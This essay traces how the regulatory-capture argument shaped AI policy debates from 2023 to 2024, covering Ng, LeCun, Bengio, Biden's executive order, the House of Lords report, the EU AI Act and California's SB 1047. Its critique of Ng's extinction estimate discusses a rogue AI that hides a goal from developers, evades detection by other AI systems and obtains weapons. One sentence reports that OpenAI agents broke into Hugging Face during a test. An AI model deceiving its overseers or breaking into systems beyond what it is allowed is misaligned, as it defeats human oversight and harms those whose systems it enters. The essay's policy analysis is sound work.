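Bengio disputed the claim about risk more directly and accepted part of the claim about the rules' effects. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he said of LeCun's assurances that "he doesn't know — nobody knows", and called it dangerous to dismiss the threat without strong evidence that it couldn't happen. But he also called the concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk, and told governments to listen to independent voices as well as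 technology companies. He shared the critics' concern about who would advise governments but still wanted the rules.

Ng later answered arguments like Bengio's by saying that nobody can prove a negative. He said he could no more show that AI won't kill everyone than show that radio signals from Earth won't bring aliens to wipe us out. That is a fair objection to demands for proof about AI in general, but Bengio's proposal to the Senate in December was narrower. He wanted the developer of a potentially dangerous system to show that the system was safe, as a drug company must for a new drug. It is doubtful that a developer could do that for a general-purpose model, but that depends on testing methods, not on proving a negative for all time.

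### The Mozilla letter

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* as the Bletchley summit met. The open letter eventually collected more than 1,800 signatures. Ng and LeCun signed, as did Arthur Mensch, whose French start-up Mistral publishes model weights, Anjney Midha of a16z, and Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the June critique of licensing. People from groups that usually criticise technology companies, including AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, also signed. Andreessen had described the supporters of AI regulation as a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, and the letter's signatories likewise combined people with a commercial interest and public-interest campaigners.

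The signatories accepted that open models carry risks but said that proprietary models do too. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that a rush toward "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. They accused nobody of bad faith and largely avoided the dispute over AI's risks. They also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so the letter gave little help to legislators, who had to settle that question.

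### The 10^26 reporting rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Its most disputed provision used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make some AI developers report to the government. According to *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, an article in Ng's newsletter The Batch, the duty applied to anyone training a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers had to notify the government and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold was lower for models trained on biological sequences, and operators of very large computing clusters also had to report.

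The threshold was high for 2023. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites a report that officials had set it to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold. GPT-4's figure was secret, but Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* repeats a rumour of about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.

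The Batch found "much good" in the order but called foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build products on, "the wrong focus". It argued that reporting requirements slow the development of basic technology, and that governments should regulate uses with known risks, such as loan underwriting, medical devices and self-driving cars.

On 3 November 2023, academics, venture capitalists and start-up founders sent Biden an open letter protesting his executive order on AI (*The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 2024). The venture capital firm a16z organised the letter. Martin Casado, a general partner there, told the Press Herald that compulsory reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. A few months later Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, told Axios that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source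 software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024).

The reporting rule in the executive order was not obvious evidence of regulatory capture. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model, and a start-up had nothing to report unless it used several times as much computing as GPT-4 was thought to have needed. The first companies required to report would have been OpenAI, Google and their closest rivals. Critics had a stronger case about the rule's later effects. As computing became cheaper, smaller firms would cross the threshold unless the Commerce Department updated it, as the order required, and knowing who was training large models would make it easier for the government to license them later. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, judged the order good news for openness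 "on paper", but wrote that much depended on the details.

Those details were tested only briefly before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in 2024 that kept the same threshold, according to the law firm Covington & Burling.

### Ng's statement to the Senate

On 6 December Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a closed forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". Fifteen people submitted written statements beforehand, among them Ng, Casado, Bengio, and representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, asked participants to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. Ng's written statement had compared AI with electricity in its opening section.

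*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* distinguishes a technology, such as an electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive a dangerous medical device, an armed drone or machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors. Ng thought the order's compute threshold was a mistake, like regulating motors by horsepower, because a small model can also give bad medical advice or control a weapon.

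The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks size itself makes a model dangerous. But the threshold was only a proxy for capability, and a bigger model can often do things that a smaller one can't do at all, whereas a bigger motor just turns the same shaft harder. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, recalled that GPT-2 couldn't reliably count to ten in 2019 and that similar but larger systems were writing software four years later. Ng's approach also assumes that somebody runs the application and answers to a regulator. That assumption holds for a hospital or a bank, but much less well for a criminal who downloads a model.

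Ng did want stricter rules for companies with more users. He pointed out that the federal workplace-safety agency asks more of large employers than of small ones. A chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100, and its owner can afford more lawyers. This is a serious answer to the capture problem, because a start-up would face heavier rules only as it grew and became more able to pay for compliance. The approach suits misinformation and manipulation, where harm grows with the audience. It fits biological weapons badly, since one user out of a hundred could be enough to cause the harm.

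Ng named three groups that gain from fear of AI. Large companies, some of which would rather not compete with open source, could use it to win licensing or reporting rules that "pull up the ladder". Non-profits could raise money to "fight the phantoms they conjured". Individuals could gain visibility and speaking fees. Ng granted that some who voice these fears are sincere. Andreessen had made a similar charge against paid campaigners, and here too only the companies' incentive concerns barriers to entry. People on the other side of the debate also have incentives. Ng himself ran AI Fund, which backs AI start-ups.

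In November, Ng (2023) wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* that senior US officials tended to meet talk of extinction with "eye-rolls", and that those who wanted to slow open source were worried about foreign adversaries using it for military or economic advantage. If he was right, companies spreading fear of extinction were gaining little from it in Washington. Yet in December, according to Business Insider, he complained that the May statement on extinction had distorted "thinking among the regulators". He may have meant European regulators, since he thought officials in Europe took extinction more seriously.

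Ng was more specific about particular dangers than most critics. He argued that AI that finds software flaws helps defenders, who can patch them, unless an attacker such as a hostile state has much better tools than its victim. He also argued that a chatbot's instructions don't make it easy to build a biological weapon, just as they don't make it easy to win an Olympic medal. He suggested that, as a warning sign, drug companies should be producing large numbers of cheap new cures before terrorists can use AI to make pathogens cheaply. This idea is testable, but the warning might come late because new cures have to go through clinical trials and weapons don't.

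### The one-in-ten-million estimate

Ng wanted people to replace vague alarm with arithmetic. His method was to list the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply. For human extinction through an AI takeover in the next 100 years he used these steps:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1 percent.
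2. Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 percent.
3. It gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1 percent.

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million. Ng noted that at that rate, this cause would be expected to end humanity about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but still thought the risk was "vanishingly small".

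Multiplying the three figures is correct only if each is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. For steps A, B and C, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). If the figures are instead separate, overall probabilities, the joint probability depends on how closely the steps are linked, and the figures imply only that it can't exceed the smallest of them. It could be as high as 0.1 percent, which is 10,000 times Ng's result.

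His wording suggests that he meant the second and third figures as conditional probabilities. If so, the multiplication is valid, but 1 percent is a bold estimate. An AI that has hidden a murderous goal from its developers has already deceived careful observers, so it has a better than average chance of deceiving other systems, which may share its faults if companies train them in similar ways. The skills that let it avoid detection would also help it get weapons or manipulate the people who control them.

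The first figure is also fragile because it covers every leading system over a whole century. A 0.1 percent chance each year would come to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent, over 100 years. The table shows the results with a first step of 10 percent, and with later steps that become more likely once the first has occurred. The changed inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumption | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
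|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Higher first step | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Correlated later steps | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both changes | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 200 |

So the method can produce a negligible number or an alarming one, depending on inputs for which nobody had data. It also covers only one route to extinction, and a full estimate would have to add the others. Ng defended his first figure by saying that advanced AI already knew that people want it to obey the law and avoid harm. That premise looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Still, writing the steps down was useful because a reader who disagrees with Ng can say which number is wrong, which most arguments about extinction in 2023 did not allow.

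Ng asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to write realistic scenarios and estimate their odds, so that the matter wouldn't rest on his guess. He also supported mandatory transparency, and wanted to extend a pending bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would open up data from social-media companies, to any company that delivers content to a large audience. Whistleblowers, reporters and luck had exposed the harms of social media, and he thought AI needed a more reliable way of exposing harms.

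This is in tension with Ng's objection to the executive order. In an earlier letter, *What Lawmakers Need to Know About AI*, he had argued that few people have the information needed to regulate AI and that governments must get it. An agency estimating the odds of an AI-assisted cyberattack would want red-team results from the most capable models, which the order required developers to share. Ng's transparency rule would reveal how products affect their users but would not cover powerful unreleased models.

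### Casado's statement and the black box

Casado (2023), in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, began by arguing that "AI doomerism" offered little or no data and distracted from cybersecurity and consumer protection. He then made the effect claim, warning that licensing would create frameworks that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of start-ups. He also warned that excessive rules would hand leadership to China. His best point was that universities can rarely afford to train large models and would struggle to study AI if companies stopped publishing them. Unlike Ng, he proposed no rules of his own.

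Casado's argument for the safety of open models contained a serious error. He wrote that open source is secure because thousands of people examine the code and find its flaws. People can read source code, but a model's weights don't tell them why it gives a particular answer, which is why researchers call such models black boxes. Casado claimed that recent advances had "now solved this problem", but researchers could explain only small parts of some models' behaviour, and he later admitted that the claim was false. It had also appeared in the firm's letter to Biden, which LeCun signed. Without that claim, Casado's argument shows that outsiders can test a published model, which is valuable, but not that they can inspect it for hidden faults as they would a program.

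At the same forum, Bengio said the opposite, that developers couldn't verify which goals training had given a model. He also reported that researchers had stripped the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether developers could publish the weights of a very powerful model. Since that could leave power in too few hands, he proposed several non-profit AI laboratories, funded by different democratic governments, that would share information and help defend against a rogue system. Few supporters of safety rules had offered such a direct remedy for concentrated power. The laboratories would be expensive, and the governments funding them may be tempted to use them for their own ends.

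Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, rejected the premise that Ng and Casado shared. Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects people to lose control of very capable AI, argued that policymakers couldn't apply the approach of the past fifty years to general AI.

Schumer (2023) drew on both sides in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*. He said that competition among open-source developers could help produce safety controls if the leading companies became more open. He also wanted enforceable guardrails against a race to the bottom and federal support for research on making AI follow its developers' intentions.

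## The first officials to adopt the argument, in London, Brussels and Washington

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, was one of the first official bodies to adopt the capture argument. While Schumer held his forums in Washington, the committee was asking similar questions about large language models. Baroness Stowell, a Conservative peer, chaired the inquiry. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence, and it published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024.

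### What the Lords wrote about capture

The committee judged the risk of capture "real and growing" and described two ways it could happen. Companies could bring it about by lobbying, or officials without technical knowledge could come to depend on a few private experts for their policies and standards. Either could create a barrier to entry. The second could happen without anyone intending it, and the committee wanted safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink".

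The committee's footnotes show where the idea came from. As evidence of "mounting concern" about capture, it cited Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor; written submissions from a16z, OpenUK (a trade body for open technology) and a company called Nquiring Minds; and a Bloomberg article about Hassabis's reply to LeCun. It then quoted a16z's warning against a "government-protected cartel", nearly the phrase Andreessen had used in his essay. The Lords therefore received the venture-capital version of the argument directly and LeCun's version through the press. Lawrence told the committee there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", even though his chair is named after DeepMind, one of the companies LeCun had accused.

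The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee accepted the effect claim, at least as a danger to guard against, and made a milder, more even-handed version of a16z's motive claim. It wrote that developers of open and closed models were in a race and that "each is seeking a beneficial regulatory framework". Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed the Frontier Model Forum to represent their side, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promoted open science. Stowell was blunter in her own statement. Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs* quotes her warning about "exaggerated predictions of an AI-driven apocalypse, coming from some of the tech firms", which she feared could lead to policies that closed down open-source development.

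The committee accepted only part of the risk claim. It called concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, exaggerated, and thought such a disaster almost certain not to happen within three years and highly unlikely within ten. It defined catastrophes separately, as events that cause more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It thought these unlikely within three years but wouldn't rule them out, and it was troubled that the government's chief scientific adviser knew of no agreed warning signs. It therefore asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, and said that relying on voluntary promises from a few firms "would be naïve".

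The Lords committee was worried about capture but still wanted compulsory tests. Air Street Press, published by a venture investor who had given evidence to the inquiry, overlooked the second point when it told its readers that the Lords had called on the government to reject "the safety panic + regulatory capture".

The committee declined to take a side on open models. Google DeepMind warned it that nobody can recall a model once it is published. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which is known for publishing its models, argued that weak competition policy had already left the world with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers. The committee accepted that the spread of highly capable open models was a credible security risk, but thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. It also pointed out that hackers, spies and disgruntled employees can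 steal or leak closed models. It recommended making market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and sparing open models that pose little risk.

### What the British government did with it

The committee proposed mostly procedural remedies for capture. Officials would measure how new policies and standards affected competition, appoint people to argue against their own proposals, and publish draft technical standards for consultation. The committee also wanted more openness about appointments. Ian Hogarth, an investor who chaired the government's AI taskforce and then its AI Safety Institute, had put money into companies in the field he was overseeing. The peers found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy and praised him for taking the job at a financial loss, but objected that the public couldn't tell what he had done about the conflicts or when he had to finish.

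Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, replied in April. She agreed that open-source AI mattered for competition and promised that any future rules for highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted" and designed to limit harm to open-source work (Donelan, 2024). The only safeguard against capture that the government mentioned was its conflict-of-interest process, which required researchers joining the AI Safety Institute to declare any conflicts and provided for mitigating them. The government thought binding requirements on the most powerful models might become necessary, but it wouldn't rush to legislate.

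Stowell (2024) replied for the committee that she was "disappointed" with that answer and that safeguards had to go beyond declaring interests. She warned that even an unfounded impression that AI policymakers and technology leaders were too close could do lasting damage to public trust. She has a point, because a conflict-of-interest process deals with matters such as shareholdings but does nothing about an honest expert who has spent a career at one company and thinks its testing methods are the natural ones.

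The peers debated the report in November 2024, under a new Labour government. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell welcomed the department's decision to publish the conflicts of interest of key senior figures, which was one of the committee's smaller requests. She still wanted mandatory tests, and asked the minister to promise that they would apply only to the largest and riskiest models. Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after the report, praised it and shared its policy but was less sceptical about the danger. He said that AI could pose an extinction risk and needed a regulatory response.

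### Brussels and the national champions

The European dispute peaked earlier, and its participants used a different argument. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing that approach. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reports that companies would at first face no sanctions for breaking the codes.

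According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, Germany, France and Italy argued that the Act was meant to regulate applications of AI, and that the inherent risks lay in those applications rather than in the technology itself. Ng made much the same argument to the US Senate the next month. The three governments didn't need to get it from him, because the Act had been built on that distinction since 2021.

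Their second argument, about smaller European companies, is hard to reconcile with the capture argument. According to The Decoder, the code of conduct was originally supposed to bind only the major providers, mostly American. The three governments feared that exempting smaller European providers would make customers trust them less. They therefore rejected a rule whose direct costs would have fallen on the incumbents. A critic who expects safety rules to protect big companies would normally ask for the exemption that these governments turned down.

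Two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had pressed for lighter rules. Mistral's best-connected advocate was Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022 and by then an adviser to the company and a shareholder in it. He warned publicly that the Act could kill Mistral. He had also helped organise an open letter against the Parliament's draft in June 2023, which LeCun and more than 150 executives signed. In September the French government appointed O, LeCun and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, to a new committee advising it on generative AI.

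LeCun therefore had a direct channel to French officials two months before the joint paper. In press accounts of the paper, however, the governments don't repeat his accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, or accuse any company of inventing dangers to win regulation. They argued that strict rules would hurt smaller European firms, a version of the effect claim, and that a model isn't dangerous until somebody applies it, a mild version of the risk claim. President Emmanuel Macron stated the motive openly after the negotiators reached a deal in December. He complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and compared France's position with that of Britain, which would have no such rules.

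This is an argument for national champions, companies that a government protects because it wants its own country to have a leading firm. It can overlap with the worry about capture, since both favour challengers to the American giants. But someone who worries about capture should also worry when a former minister with shares in a company campaigns to weaken a law that would bind it. If the rule was in the public interest and his campaign helped to change it, the case would be closer to the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss describe than to anything LeCun had alleged. Both conditions are hard to establish. German and Italian officials had their own reasons, and O may well have believed what he said.

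In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Mistral released its new flagship model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, said that the story about a European champion now looked like a front for lobbying by American Big Tech. A small investment made after the negotiations can't prove that, but it does show how quickly a company that presents itself as the open challenger can come to share an interest with an incumbent.

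### What the AI Act requires

The three governments didn't get the voluntary system they wanted. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, imposes binding duties, backed by fines, on developers of what it calls general-purpose AI models. Those duties were due to apply from August 2025. Codes of practice remained as one way for developers to show that they comply.

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. GPT-4, by the rumoured figure, would have been above the European threshold and below the American one. A developer whose model crosses the European threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also move the threshold, or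 classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

Developers of open models get a partial exemption. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer who charges for the model does not qualify. The table shows which obligations still apply to exempt developers.

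| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

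For an open developer below the threshold, this is a modest burden, though the two remaining duties are awkward for anyone who has trained a model on other people's books and articles. The exemption doesn't cover models above the threshold, where the capture argument matters most. Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and says the largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Act allows such a release, but the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, which is much harder for a published model. The provision most likely to discourage open releases therefore fell first on one of the richest companies in the industry rather than a small entrant, though companies that build products on Llama could still be affected.

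### Vance and Cruz

In Washington, Republicans were taking up the argument. J. D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, made it at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July 2024. According to VentureBeat, he said that chief executives of large technology companies, which already had an advantage in AI, often came to talk about "the terrible safety dangers" and urged Congress to regulate quickly. He worried that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", the result would favour those companies over consumers.

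Vance made the effect claim outright and hinted at the motive claim. He didn't deny in that passage that the dangers were real. His remark was cautious, and it was a sound warning about whom legislators listen to, since Altman's testimony had impressed several senators the year before. Fortune (2024) later described Vance as a strong supporter of open-source AI, in an article about a Commerce Department report that found too little evidence to restrict open weights.

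After Trump chose Vance as his running mate on 15 July, admirers on X circulated the line "The solution is open source" as if he had said it at the hearing, but VentureBeat couldn't find it in the transcript. Vance had written it on X in March, while complaining about left-wing bias in chatbots, so his enthusiasm for open models also had a source unrelated to barriers to entry.

Vance did not name a source for his argument, but he had worked in venture capital, where it came from. The investor Peter Thiel had backed him, and Andreessen had put money into Narya, the fund Vance co-founded. He had probably heard the argument from investors, but these connections don't show that he got it from them. Suspicion of Big Tech was common among Republicans like him before anyone proposed to license AI.

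Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in an opening statement that governments throughout history had "overstated risk in order to protect incumbent operators". The statement is printed in the committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). In it, he also said that the Biden administration was relying on "hysterical doomsday prophecies", and that some of the officials writing AI guidance had recently worked for the big technology companies and hoped to go back.

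He was more specific when the committee met at the end of the month to vote on a batch of AI bills. In his prepared remarks, given in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs hype their inventions as uniquely dangerous, their companies place former employees in the executive branch and in Congress, where they write the rules, and the companies then applaud the new bureaucracy. Cruz called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture". He said the existential dangers were all theoretical.

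Cruz credited no one, but his first step is so close to Ng's and Andreessen's argument that he or his staff had probably encountered it. His second step, about staff, adds the revolving door that Dal Bó had described in older industries. This step had some support at the time, as the Lords had cited a December 2023 Politico report that large technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI. Paying for staff is a plausible way to gain influence, but Cruz gave no example of a former employee who had written a bill that shut out a competitor.

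The bills under consideration also fit Cruz's argument poorly. One of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given a legal basis to the American AI Safety Institute, whose standards were voluntary. Cruz had a reply to this, having spoken on 11 July of "supposedly optional" guidance. Voluntary standards can become effectively mandatory if courts or government buyers start to treat them as the measure of good practice. But that takes time, and a start-up could ignore the guidance in the meantime.

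He also used the effect claim against a privacy bill, arguing that only giant companies would benefit from it, although the draft exempted many small businesses. His argument is less informative about AI if he makes the same objection to most federal regulation. But he didn't oppose every rule, and he sponsored the Take It Down Act, which targeted people who publish fake explicit images of real people and required platforms to remove them. The act regulated a specific harmful use, which is close to what Ng wanted.

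### The Republican platform

The platform that Republicans adopted in July 2024 dealt with AI in a couple of sentences. It promised to repeal Biden's executive order, which it said "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and proposed AI development based on free speech and human flourishing instead. It did not make the capture argument, since it did not accuse any company of exaggerating danger or discuss incumbents, open models or catastrophic risk.

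The Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's AI executive order can be traced to Trump, who told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel the order on his first day and linked it to censorship. In mid-July 2024, after the party had released its platform, Andreessen and Horowitz announced that they would support him and gave AI policy as one of their reasons. The promise suited their firm, but the platform didn't contain their reasons for backing it.

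### Khan and open weights

Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reached a similar view of open models from the left. In July 2024, she told an audience at the start-up incubator Y Combinator that open-weight models could promote competition and free start-ups from dependence on closed developers and cloud companies. She didn't treat openness as a guarantee of competition, and FTC staff had warned a year earlier that a company might publish its models to attract users and data, then close them once users would find it hard to leave.

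Khan shared the critics' fear of a few dominant companies, but she blamed the companies' control of chips, data and cloud computing, and their deals with AI developers, rather than safety rules. In January 2024 the FTC had opened an inquiry into the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. She had also argued for regulating AI in a New York Times article in May 2023, and she adopted neither the motive claim nor the risk claim. Her concern about entrenchment came from the antitrust work that had made her name years before Ng or LeCun took up the subject. She also disagreed with Paris. In a speech in March 2024 she had criticised governments that shelter national champions, citing Boeing as a warning.

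Another witness at the July hearing used the effect claim against both sides. Morgan Reed, president of the App Association, which represents small software companies, argued in a statement printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's record that small businesses "stand to lose the most" from artificial barriers such as a licensing regime. He objected to the FTC's inquiry for the same reason, since small companies depend on the services of large ones, and thought the government shouldn't discourage Amazon, Microsoft or Google from expanding into AI models. Bloomberg had reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of the association's money. A small developer might sincerely want both things Reed asked for, cheap access to Google's models and no licence for its own. But Khan's allies could reply that incumbents also benefit when regulators leave them alone.

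## California's SB 1047, 2024

While Vance and Cruz were warning the US Senate about capture in July 2024, California's legislature was close to passing a safety law for frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February, and the state Senate had passed a first version in May by 32 votes to 1. Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the state Senate the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

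SB 1047 is a better test of the capture argument than the 2023 licensing proposals, which were mostly ideas in testimony and policy papers. Wiener's bill had definitions and penalties, legislators amended it in response to criticism, and the large AI companies had to take positions on a specific text.

### What the bill required

The bill covered very few models. Under the text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had duties only if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the number in Biden's executive order, and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency would update the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million threshold would change only with inflation.

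The cost condition addressed one objection to compute thresholds, that cheaper computing would push more small developers over a fixed line. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $10 million, the bill would no longer cover a model of that size. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Time in June that the bill would not cover any existing system. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July, also fell well short of the compute threshold.

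Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would become the developer of a new covered model and take on the accompanying duties. A start-up that spent less than that adapting a published model would take on none of these duties.

The bill required the developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which the developer would publish with trade secrets removed. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, or harm on a similar scale from a model acting with little supervision. Harm from information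 an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count. From 2026 the developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, and it would have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The shutdown duty covered training and any copies "controlled by" the developer, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to switch off copies on other people's machines. Other duties would have been harder for such a company to meet. It would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor copies of it would cause critical harm, and its tests would have had to allow for people removing the safeguards. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If only the safeguards made a model's risk acceptable, the developer would probably have had to keep the weights private.

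The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those limits come to about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would consider its protocol and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

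SB 1047 did not require developers to get a licence. They decided whether their models were safe enough to release, and the state could sue developers that decided badly. The closest equivalent to the agency Altman had wanted in 2023 was a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one member from the open-source community. The board would have approved the state's thresholds, audit rules and guidance, and nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could sit on it. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would have lowered a barrier to entry by widening access to computing power, but only if the legislature later funded it.

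### How critics changed the text

Several amendments answered complaints from open-source developers:

- In the version of 16 May, according to Brookings, one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The $10 million rule for fine-tuning put a limit on that.
- The AI Alliance, the group backed by Meta and IBM, complained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers would have to be able to halt a model and everything derived from it, which is impossible once strangers have downloaded it. The final text asked for this only where the developer had control, a change that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) also describes.
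- The version that the AI Alliance criticised also covered models of "similar performance" to those above the threshold, judged by benchmarks that nobody had defined. The final text has no such clause.
- In August Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, and gave some of its powers to an existing state agency under the board.
- He also dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements by developers, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care, and confined the largest penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

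A business coalition said in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, that the changes left the vast majority of its core concerns unaddressed. Wiener also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the provision most likely to stop someone from publishing weights.

### The case against

Ng made the capture argument more explicitly than the bill's other opponents. He wrote *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, while the Frontier Model Division was still in the bill. In it he called the division's five-person board a "great target for lobbying and regulatory capture" and recommended Gurley's talk. The board could charge developers fees and change the threshold at which it supervised a fine-tuned model. Ng expected companies that wanted to stifle open source to lobby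 the board for changes that made compliance more expensive, which would shut out open-source contributors who had no revenue to pay for lobbyists, auditors and lawyers.

This argument concerns the capture of an existing agency, so it doesn't require any company to have wanted the bill. It was a reasonable objection to the draft, but it is much weaker against the final text, which removed the division and would have placed no duties on a volunteer project unless it spent $10 million on fine-tuning.

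Ng's complaint about vagueness held up better after the amendments. He asked how a team could state what harms its model might cause when leading researchers disagreed about those harms, and how it could know what a jury would consider reasonable some years later. He still opposed the bill after it passed. In *The Problem With California’s AI Bill*, Ng (2024) told Newsom that "irresponsible fear-mongering" should not lead him to "kneecap open source, and impede market competition".

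LeCun asked in June whether the bill would end California's technology industry, a remark The Nation (2024) quoted as typical of the industry's alarm. The remark is hard to take literally, because the bill's threshold was $100 million in training costs.

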